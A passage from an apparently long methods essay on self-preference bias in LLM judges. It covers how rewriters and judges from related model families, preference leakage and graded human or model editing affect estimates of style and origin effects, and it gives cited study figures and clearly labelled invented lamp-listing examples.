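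The average difference is 6.7 points, but this overstates the preference by a third. When a judge picks its own family's answer, another family loses, which also lowers the other judges' figures. On average, judges supported their own family 55.1% of the time, compared with 50% under equal treatment. This 5.1-point gap is fairer to compare with Żatuchin's premium, and it is just above the top of his interval. However, the tasks differ, and his judges always compared a model's text with a person's.

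Differences in answer quality don't seem to explain the preference. Two people who didn't know the sources agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs, and adding their verdicts to a regression left the family coefficient almost unchanged. Familiarity may explain part of the preference. Judges assigned about twice the probability to each token in their own family's answers, and adding this probability to the regression reduced the coefficient by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity caused the preference, since something else could make an answer both predictable and attractive to a judge. Chae and colleagues doubt that familiarity is enough to explain it, because judges in their experiment showed no clear preference for their own selections of ready-made sentences, which should also have been familiar.

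Position bias was severe here too. The judge chose a different answer in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. If a judge had a stable preference and followed it with probability p each time, its choice would change with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. Gemma's rate of 78.8% must therefore be at least partly due to position. Pairs with changed choices count as ties, which hides any family preference in them. Without these pairs, the average difference rises to 21.1 points, but that figure comes from a selected set of pairs and relies more on the steadier judges.

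### Models trained on another model's text

Models from different families can still be related, because developers often train one model on another's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller base models on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the newly trained models against one another.

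The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its related judge exceeds its average win rate with the two judges. If each student won 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other student's teacher, the score would be about 24%. For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell as the relation became more distant.

| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score (%) |
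|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

Leakage scores were close to zero for both kinds of student when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to recognise answers from their own students, the judges did no better than guessing, while a trained classifier identified the right student 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises the rewriter's work is therefore a poor way to check for bias.

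For the four-cell design, this means treating a fine-tuned rewriter as related to whichever model wrote its training examples. If it learned model style from GPT-4o's listings, GPT-4o shouldn't be the judge. Putting examples in a prompt seems safer than training on them, with a leakage score of −2.7%, though Li and colleagues tested this on only one pair of teacher models.

Rewriting by an outside model removes some of the trace of who wrote the text. After Qwen3-8B neutralised the style of the students' answers, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. But in a separate test against human verdicts, paraphrasing slightly increased GPT-4's bias towards related models.

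### Twenty judges with mixed results

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had almost no preference. They compared answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Each judge's score was the rate at which it chose its own answer in both orders, minus the rate at which it chose a given answer in pairs by other models. The scores ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

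This method compares one judge's reactions to different models' answers, a comparison Awuni and colleagues warn against. LongCat's answers may have had a style that most judges liked, in which case LongCat would choose them often without favouring itself. Matching the answers on quality scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a judge can disagree with the two models that gave the scores. A score near zero isn't always reassuring either. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but it almost never chose the same answer in both orders, whoever had written it.

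*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, avoids the problem by comparing how the judge that wrote an answer and outside judges rank that same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%, so withholding the names offers little protection.

For the lamp, if the rewriter and judge were related, a preference of five points would shift the style and origin estimates by 0.025 each. That hardly matters for a style effect of 0.20, but it is half of an origin effect of 0.05. Researchers who mainly want to measure the origin effect therefore need to be much stricter about using unrelated models as rewriter and judge.

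### A rewriter from a third family

The simplest precaution is to take the generator, the rewriter and the judge from three different model families. This adds almost nothing to the cost, but the families have to be separate. In one version of their study, Mahbub and Feng chose Llama 3.3 70B to swap synonyms because it wasn't one of the judges, and they called it a third party, although three of the five judges were other Llama models.

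An outside rewriter also introduces a second model style. HM has the rewriter's style and MM has the generator's, and judges may prefer one of them. In the tables that Żatuchin rebuilt, the most and least popular generators differed by 18 to 26 points, far more than any own-model premium. Some of that gap must reflect content and quality. But if the rewriter's style were worth even 0.10 more than the generator's, the style estimate would rise by 0.05 and an origin effect of 0.05 would disappear. If the rewriter produced all four cells, as in the equal-pass design, both model-style listings would have the rewriter's style.

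### Several rewriters and several judges

With only one rewriter, a researcher can't tell a preference for model style in general from a preference for that rewriter's writing. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, used three rewriters to test whether rewriting hides a scientist's native language. Two fine-tuned classifiers, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, predicted the language from paper abstracts. Neither classified its own rewrites, so Gemma 3 classified Qwen3's, Qwen3 classified Gemma 3's, and both classified GPT-4o's.

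| Classifier | Rewriter | Fall in F1, abstracts to 2015 | Fall in F1, abstracts from 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.354 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B | GPT-4o | 0.264 | 0.227 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-14B | 0.146 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o | 0.187 | 0.198 |

The rule is easy to copy, and GPT-4o is useful for comparing the classifiers. On the older abstracts, Gemma 3's rewrites hid the writer's native language better than GPT-4o's, and Qwen3's hid it less well. On the newer ones, the order of the three was reversed. A rewriter that works well on one set of texts may therefore do worse on another, so it makes sense to test candidates on the listings themselves.

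Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, which tested whether rewording a scientific claim changes a model's verdict on it. They used 11 models as judges and mainly one rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, from outside the judges' model families. They used most of their compute on the judges because they were studying the judges' verdicts.

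A small check used Gemma 4 as a second rewriter. More cautious wording had a similar effect with both rewriters, raising one judge's acceptance of true claims by 5.6 points with Gemma 4 and 5.4 with the main rewriter. But when the rewriters were asked to impress reviewers, acceptance of false claims fell by 2.1 points with the main rewriter and 0.3 with Gemma 4. Effects of a few points may therefore depend on the rewriter, and the effect of a text's origin could easily be that small.

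If every rewriter is paired with every judge, the researcher can put the style effect for each pair in a table and apply Żatuchin's formula, with rewriters in place of generators. Suppose the style effect averages 0.24 when models judge their own rewrites and 0.20 in the other cells. Only half of any bonus for the judge's own wording enters the style estimate, so the difference of 0.04 implies a bonus of 0.08. The other cells give a style effect without that bonus, though the researcher should also leave out pairs from the same family. The main drawback is that each rewriter produces a new set of texts, which needs its own style and content checks.

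### Base models and human rewriters

A base model guided by examples or fine-tuning could produce a more convincing MH cell, though it might not keep to the facts. Chen and colleagues found that base models also favour their own answers when they act as judges, so a base model from the judge's family could still have an advantage.

Human rewriters belong to no model family and can write in human style without being told how. But a person restyling the model's listing may add knowledge of lamps, make typing errors or use a chatbot without saying so. Most people would also find it odd to be asked to imitate a model's style convincingly. If people filled only the MH cell and a model filled HM, the effects of rewriting would probably differ between the two cells and so wouldn't cancel.

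People also cost more. At $25 an hour, the rate Yang and colleagues assume for human scoring, restyling 200 listings at ten minutes each would cost about $830, not counting any checking. A model can do the same work for a few dollars at most. A reasonable compromise is to have people restyle a small sample in both directions and check whether the judge's verdicts change as they do with the model's rewrites.

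### More models or more trials

A researcher with money left over could ask each judge more questions or add more models. Żatuchin calculated how often a future study would detect an own-model premium of 0.05 if the same models wrote and judged the texts.

| Models | Total choices at 200 per cell | Chance of detection (%) | Total choices at 1,000 per cell | Chance of detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
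| 5 | 5,000 | 66 | 25,000 | 81 |
| 8 | 12,800 | 86 | 64,000 | 96 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 92 | 100,000 | 98 |
| 15 | 45,000 | 99 | 225,000 | 100 |

Ten models with 200 choices per cell have a better chance than five with 1,000, and need fewer choices in total. The formula for the standard error of the premium shows why:

Standard error = √[(σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1)]

Here k is the number of models, n is the number of choices per cell, and p is the typical share of choices that go to the model's text, which Żatuchin sets at 0.7. He estimates σ, the variation between cells that more choices can't remove, at 0.037. One source of this variation is a judge liking a particular generator's phrasing. With five models, the standard error can't fall below 0.0185 however many choices they make, but with ten models and 200 choices per cell it is 0.0164.

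Żatuchin warns that the chances could be wrong by about ten percentage points. He also recommends including several models from each developer, because otherwise a study can't separate a model's preference for its own text from a preference for text from any model in the same family.

### Prompts and the assignment of roles

The wording of the prompt is another source of variation. Wu and colleagues wrote five prompts for each type of rewriting, randomly assigned one to each claim, and kept that assignment for every judge. This requires no more rewriting than using a single prompt. Utami and Sasano ran all three of their prompts on every abstract, which requires three times as much rewriting but allows a direct comparison of the prompts. However, their prompts ranged from light proofreading to full rewriting, and the published averages combine them.

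With five unrelated model families, there are 125 ways to assign the roles of generator, rewriter and judge, and 60 of them use three different families. A large study can run all 60. A smaller one might fix one generator, use two rewriters from other families and take its judges from the remaining two. If the question concerns one particular judge, such as the assistant on a shopping site, the researcher can't vary the judge and should instead use more rewriters from outside the judge's family.

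## Human-edited and model-edited texts as graded stimuli

A complete rewrite is only one way people use models. A seller may have a chatbot tidy two sentences of a listing, or take a chatbot's draft and change the parts that sound wrong. These hybrid texts are partly a person's work and partly a model's. In experiments, they fill in the steps between the four cells, so a researcher can see how a judge's preference changes as the style changes gradually.

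### Two series of listings

One series starts from the seller's lamp listing, and a model edits more of it at each step. The other starts from the model's listing, and a person does the editing. The first steps might look like this:

- Seller's listing, lightly edited by a model: "Solid little clamp lamp. Fits desks up to 5 cm thick and bends in any direction. Bulb not included. Mine has been on the workbench for two years."
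- Model's listing, lightly edited by a person: "Brighten your workspace with this clamp lamp. The arm bends so the light goes where you need it, and the sturdy clamp takes desks up to 5 cm. Bulb sold separately."

Origin depends on who wrote the first draft, so it stays the same along each series. With enough editing, the seller's series ends at HM and the model's at MH.

The researcher measures the style of every version, for instance with a style embedding, on a scale where 0 is typical of human listings and 1 is typical of model listings. The researcher then plots the judge's preference against measured style, with one curve for each series. If the curves coincide, style accounts for the preference. If one curve is higher than the other by a constant amount, the judge is also responding to something that remains from the first draft, which could be its content, its quality or a trace of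 its author.

The table shows how often two judges recommend the lamp. All values are invented.

| Listing | Measured style | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's, untouched | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Seller's, light model editing | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Seller's, heavy model editing | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Seller's, full model rewrite | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Model's, untouched | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
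| Model's, light human editing | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Model's, heavy human editing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Model's, full human rewrite | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Judge A responds only to style, so all eight of its values lie on the line 0.40 + 0.20 × style score. Judge B adds 0.05 for any text a model drafted. Each series includes a listing with a style score of 0.30. Judge A recommends the lamp equally often with either listing, while judge B recommends it 5 percentage points more often with the model-drafted one.

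Neither full rewrite reaches its target style. The four-cell formulas, which use only the untouched listings and the full rewrites, would give judge A a style effect of 0.16 and an origin effect of 0.04, although origin has no effect on this judge. Plotting against measured style avoids this error because it doesn't require the rewrites to reach their target style.

With real data, the points scatter and the researcher has to fit the lines:

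preference = α + β × style + γ × (1 if a model wrote the first draft, otherwise 0) + noise

Here β is the effect of going from human to model style, and γ is the gap between the lines.

### What can distort the gap

Random errors in the style measure can create a false gap between the two series because they flatten the fitted slope, say from 0.20 to 0.16 for judge A. The average style score is 0.45 in the seller's series and 0.65 in the model's, so style causes a difference of 0.04 between judge A's averages for the two series. The flattened slope accounts for only 0.032 of this difference, and γ includes the other 0.008. If the average style scores were 0.80 apart, the false gap would be 0.032. The two series should therefore overlap in style as much as possible.

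The rewriting effect can also distort the gap. Suppose a complete edit in either direction adds 0.04 for judge A, and a partial edit adds proportionally less. The seller's series now rises from 0.40 at the human end to 0.64 at the model end, while the model's series falls from 0.60 at the model end to 0.44 at the human end. The lines cross in the middle, and a researcher who had only texts near the human end would mistake the 0.04 gap between the series for an effect of origin.

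A real interaction between style and origin would look the same, as in the four-cell design. Two control series would help tell these explanations apart. In one, people revise the seller's listing in their own style, and in the other, a model revises the model's listing. These series would show the effect of each editor's work when the text's style stays roughly the same.

### Human papers polished in steps

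*LLM-REVal* includes a series of the first kind. The researchers took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had DeepSeek models write 100 more papers from the same keywords. With DeepSeek-R1 as reviewer, the model-written papers scored 6.21 on average and the human papers 5.94. To test whether style contributed to the difference, the researchers had a model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph, aiming to change the phrasing but not the content.

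Scores reportedly rose significantly with the share of the text that was polished, which was 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. At 40%, the mean score had risen from 5.69 to 5.94. The simulation accepts papers that average at least 6, so a gain of this size could get a borderline paper accepted.

The gain of 0.25 is nearly as large as the gap between human and model papers, but style may not explain that gap. The polished papers started below the human average of 5.94, so they were probably a weaker group. If the researchers picked them for their low scores, some would have scored higher on a second review without any polishing.

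Another part of the study suggests how much selection can matter. DeepSeek-V3 revised 22 model-written papers that DeepSeek-R1 had scored low, using DeepSeek-R1's reviews as a guide. DeepSeek-R1 then scored them 0.30 higher. For three other reviewers, whose scores weren't used to choose the papers, the gains were 0.00, 0.10 and 0.19. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek-R1 may also have given higher scores to revisions that addressed its own criticisms. But if every level starts from the same papers, selection can't explain why scores keep rising as the share of polished text increases.

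Polishing made the human papers more like the model papers in length and vocabulary, but not in sentence structure. The researchers also measured how such features correlated with scores across all 200 papers. For varied vocabulary, for example, the correlation was 0.28. This doesn't show that varied vocabulary raises scores, because the model papers had both more varied vocabulary and higher scores. Pooling the two groups would produce a correlation even if vocabulary made no difference within either group. Fitting a separate line for each group, as in the lamp example, avoids this problem.

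The study has no series in which people edit the model papers, so it can't show whether a gap would remain if the styles were equal. There is reason to expect one, because human papers whose abstracts contained more words such as "bias" and "risk" scored lower, while model papers with more of these words scored higher. Polishing that preserves content would leave that difference in place.

The model papers' advantage is unlikely to come from better research, since the model predicted its experimental results instead of running experiments. Annotators who didn't know who wrote each paper compared the 15 pairs in which the model paper had the largest lead. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the model paper in 33.3%.

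### How far people move a model's draft

For the second series, a researcher needs people who can edit a model's draft into human style. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*. The 81 people in the final sample worked on texts where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apologies. Each person wrote two texts unaided. For the other tasks, they listed details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it until it sounded like them.

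The table gives differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. The first three rows use the LUAR style embedding.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the writer's unaided text, after editing against before | 0.55 |
| Similarity to model text, after editing against before | −0.41 |
| Edited text's similarity to the writer's unaided text, against its similarity to model text | −1.43 |
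| Writer's rating of how well the text captures their style, edited against unaided | 0.01 |

Editing moved the drafts towards the writer's own style and away from the model's, but the edited texts were still much closer to the model's. A second style embedding gave the same result, with a larger remaining difference of −2.30. However, the writers rated the edited texts as much like themselves as the ones they had written alone. Their ratings of the edited texts correlated with measured similarity at only 0.244.

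The writers may still be right. The embedding may respond to features that they don't consider part of their style, and the unaided texts used for comparison came from different tasks, which could make a writer's own style harder to match. But an editor's feeling that a text now sounds human is not enough to place it on the style scale.

Edits had very different effects in two published examples. One person changed about a third of the words in an apology, switching to British spelling and adding remarks such as "to put it mildly!" Its similarity to the writer's unaided text rose by 0.202, and Pangram's score fell from almost 1 to almost 0. Another person changed about 9% of the words in a set of wedding vows, and neither measure improved. Pangram's score may be a poor scale for graded texts if a partial edit can move it across almost its whole range.

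People also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts they edited. In an experiment on style, those corrections would be leakage, so it would be better to settle the facts before editing starts. Ordinary editing left most drafts close to model style, so the second series may cover only the model end of the scale. In that case, the two curves can be compared only at that end, unless some editors are told to change much more.

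### Readers choosing among three abstracts

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave 69 readers with a background in machine learning or statistics three abstracts of the same paper: the original, from before ChatGPT's release; a rewrite of the original by Llama 3.1 8B; and an abstract the model wrote from the full paper. They therefore tested both ends of the seller's series (HH and HM) but only the untouched end of the model's (MM). They call the second abstract "edited", but it was a single full rewrite, so the study did not test smaller amounts of editing.

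Overall, readers chose the edited abstract 45% of the time and each of the others 27% to 28% of the time. This preference came mainly from readers who had been told how each abstract was produced. They chose the edited one 55% of the time. Readers who hadn't been told showed no significant preference among the three types. I infer from the published figures that they chose the edited abstract about 34% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance.

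These readers couldn't identify the types either. They guessed correctly 35 times out of 98 (36%), so the 45% is mostly evidence about labels. People may like the idea of a human abstract improved by a model because they expect it to combine the researcher's knowledge with the model's clarity.

The unlabelled result fits a flat curve, in which neither style nor origin matters to readers, but it is imprecise. With 98 choices, the margin of error for a share of one third is at least nine percentage points, so a moderate preference could have gone unnoticed. The prompts also told Llama to follow a publisher's guidelines for abstracts, which gave readers a reason other than typical model style to prefer its versions.

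### Measuring how much editing a text received

The simplest measure of the amount of editing, or dose, is edit distance. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Counting words instead of characters and dividing by the text's length gives a rate, such as one third and 9% in the examples by Baumler and colleagues.

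A more informative measure separates how many words changed from how deeply they changed:

Dose = share of words changed × average depth of change

If a model makes small changes to 80% of the words in a listing, with an average depth of 0.2, the dose is 0.16. Replacing 20% of the words almost completely, with a depth of 0.8, gives the same dose. A judge might react quite differently to these two listings, so it is worth recording both the share of words changed and the average depth.

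In *MIXDETECT*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate both from the edited text alone. To create the training data, they aligned human texts with AI-edited versions. An unchanged word has a dose of 0 and an inserted word a dose of 1. For a substituted word, depth is 1 minus the similarity between numerical representations of the old and new words in context. The table gives rank correlations between the model's estimates for whole texts and other measures. A correlation of 1 means that both put the texts in the same order.

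| MixDetect's estimate | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words changed | Alignment with the source | 0.878 |
| Depth of change | Alignment with the source | 0.640 |
| Dose | Alignment with the source | 0.861 |
| Dose | EditLens, an earlier estimator | 0.913 |

The last figure rises to 0.939 if the training data also include fully model-written texts. Depth is harder to estimate than share, and for individual substituted words the correlation is only 0.384.

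Depth also combines changes in style with changes in meaning. Replacing "bends" with "adjusts" might count as a shallow edit because the words mean similar things in the listing, even though "adjusts" sounds more like model writing. Deleted words don't appear in the edited text, so they receive no label, and removing "sorry" from the seller's listing would add nothing directly to the reference dose.

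In a controlled experiment, the researcher has both the source and the edited version and can compute the share and depth directly. An estimator is more useful for texts found elsewhere, or as an additional check on style.

### Equal editing, unequal change in style

Deleting ", sorry" removes seven characters from the seller's listing and makes the listing noticeably less personal. Changing "workbench" to "drafting table" takes more edits but hardly affects the style. Edit distance counts every change, including those that don't move the text towards either style.

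Whether editing raises or lowers the estimated dose depends on the editor and the starting text. Bao and colleagues checked this by applying MixDetect to several existing collections of edited texts. The table shows the average change, estimated with the version of MixDetect trained without fully model-written texts.

| Edit | Change in MixDetect's score |
|---|---|
| People revise drafts by people | 0.00 |
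| A model edits the same human drafts | +0.58 |
| GPT-4o edits model text, three prompts | +0.06 to +0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B edits model text, three prompts | +0.10 to +0.16 |
| Experts edit model answers | −0.07 |
| Professional writers edit model text | −0.19 |

For professional writers, larger edits went with larger falls in the score (a correlation of −0.750). Edit distance can therefore be a reasonable guide within one series, where the editor and the kind of draft stay the same. But it can't place the two series on a common scale, because changing 30% of the words might move the seller's listing much further than it moves the model's.

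MixDetect is also an imperfect scale. When professional writers edited a text, the score fell by 0.309 in the passages they changed, but also by 0.106 in passages they left alone. A word's score evidently depends on the surrounding text, so the estimate for one sentence doesn't reliably show what an editor did to it.

### When editors choose how much to change

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, measured how much people edit published abstracts and GPT-4o's abstracts of the same papers. They asked 300 people with a degree and a background in computer science to prepare three abstracts each for an imaginary conference. Each person received only one kind of abstract and was either told or not told the source. The table gives the average edit distance in characters for the 297 people whose responses were usable.

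| Starting abstract | Source not stated | Source stated |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 310 | 248 |
| GPT-4o | 245 | 211 |

Without source information, people changed the human abstracts by about 65 characters more than GPT-4o's, though those with doctorates changed GPT-4o's more. When people knew the source, the overall difference was 37 characters and no longer significant. Individual editors varied widely, with standard deviations of about 230 to 350 characters.

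The researchers assigned the starting abstract at random but not the amount of editing, so it is fair to compare abstracts by origin but not by how heavily they were edited. People edited less when they found an abstract more readable, and they rated GPT-4o's as slightly more readable on average (73 against 68 out of 100). A group of heavily edited texts will therefore contain more drafts that started out hard to read, and a different mix of editors.

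Suppose editing has no effect on how often a judge recommends a listing. Editors lightly change 100 clear listings, which the judge recommends 60% of the time, and heavily change 100 muddled ones, which it recommends 40% of the time. On a dose curve, heavy editing would appear to lower the recommendation rate by 20 percentage points, and a more accurate measure of editing wouldn't correct this.

The bias can also favor edited texts. Hazra and colleagues found that abstracts with more edits were more likely to be accepted. But reviewers compared each abstract with the published original, and acceptance required a score above 50, where 50 meant equally good. An unedited human abstract is identical to the original, so it should score exactly 50 and fail. Some of the benefit of editing is therefore built into the scoring. GPT-4o's abstracts were accepted slightly more often when editors knew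 the source (77% against 71%), but the amount of editing is a poor explanation because those editors changed less. The difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.081).

Excluding people who edit too little causes a related problem. Baumler and colleagues set no minimum amount of editing, but they dropped participants who never edited a draft or didn't finish, leaving 81 of 100. Dropping those who never edited makes sense for a study of what editing achieves, though it probably makes the average change larger than it would be among everyone who received a draft.

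### Assigning the level of editing

The researcher can fix this by deciding how much editing each draft receives. Ideally, every draft appears at every editing level, so that each comparison uses the same first draft. If that isn't feasible, the researcher can assign levels at random among drafts of the same origin. Editors should not know a draft's origin, because knowing it changed how much participants edited in Hazra and colleagues' study.

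For long texts, a researcher can edit a random selection of paragraphs and add more at each step. A listing is too short for that, but an editor can edit the whole text once, and the researcher can then keep a random third or two thirds of the changes. This way, the editor's skill and taste are the same at every level. Some changes depend on one another, so someone has to check that the intermediate versions still read properly. Mixing two styles might also put a judge off in a way that neither style would alone.

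Asking a model for a certain amount of editing works less well. When researchers requested different degrees of AI polishing, MixDetect's dose correlated at 0.578 with the requested degree and at 0.507 with the requested share of text. Some of the mismatch may be MixDetect's error, but a request for "light" editing doesn't guarantee a light edit.

When the result differs from the assignment, regrouping the texts by how much they actually changed brings back the original problem, because some drafts are easier to change than others. It is safer to keep the assigned groups and compare their averages:

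Effect of style = (preference at heavy editing − preference at no editing) / (style at heavy editing − style at no editing)

For the seller's listing and judge A, this is (0.52 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0) = 0.20, which is correct. Random errors in the style measure also largely average out, so they don't flatten the slope as they do when a line is fitted to individual texts.

The formula assumes that the assigned editing affects the judge only through style, so each intermediate version needs the same content checks as a full rewrite.
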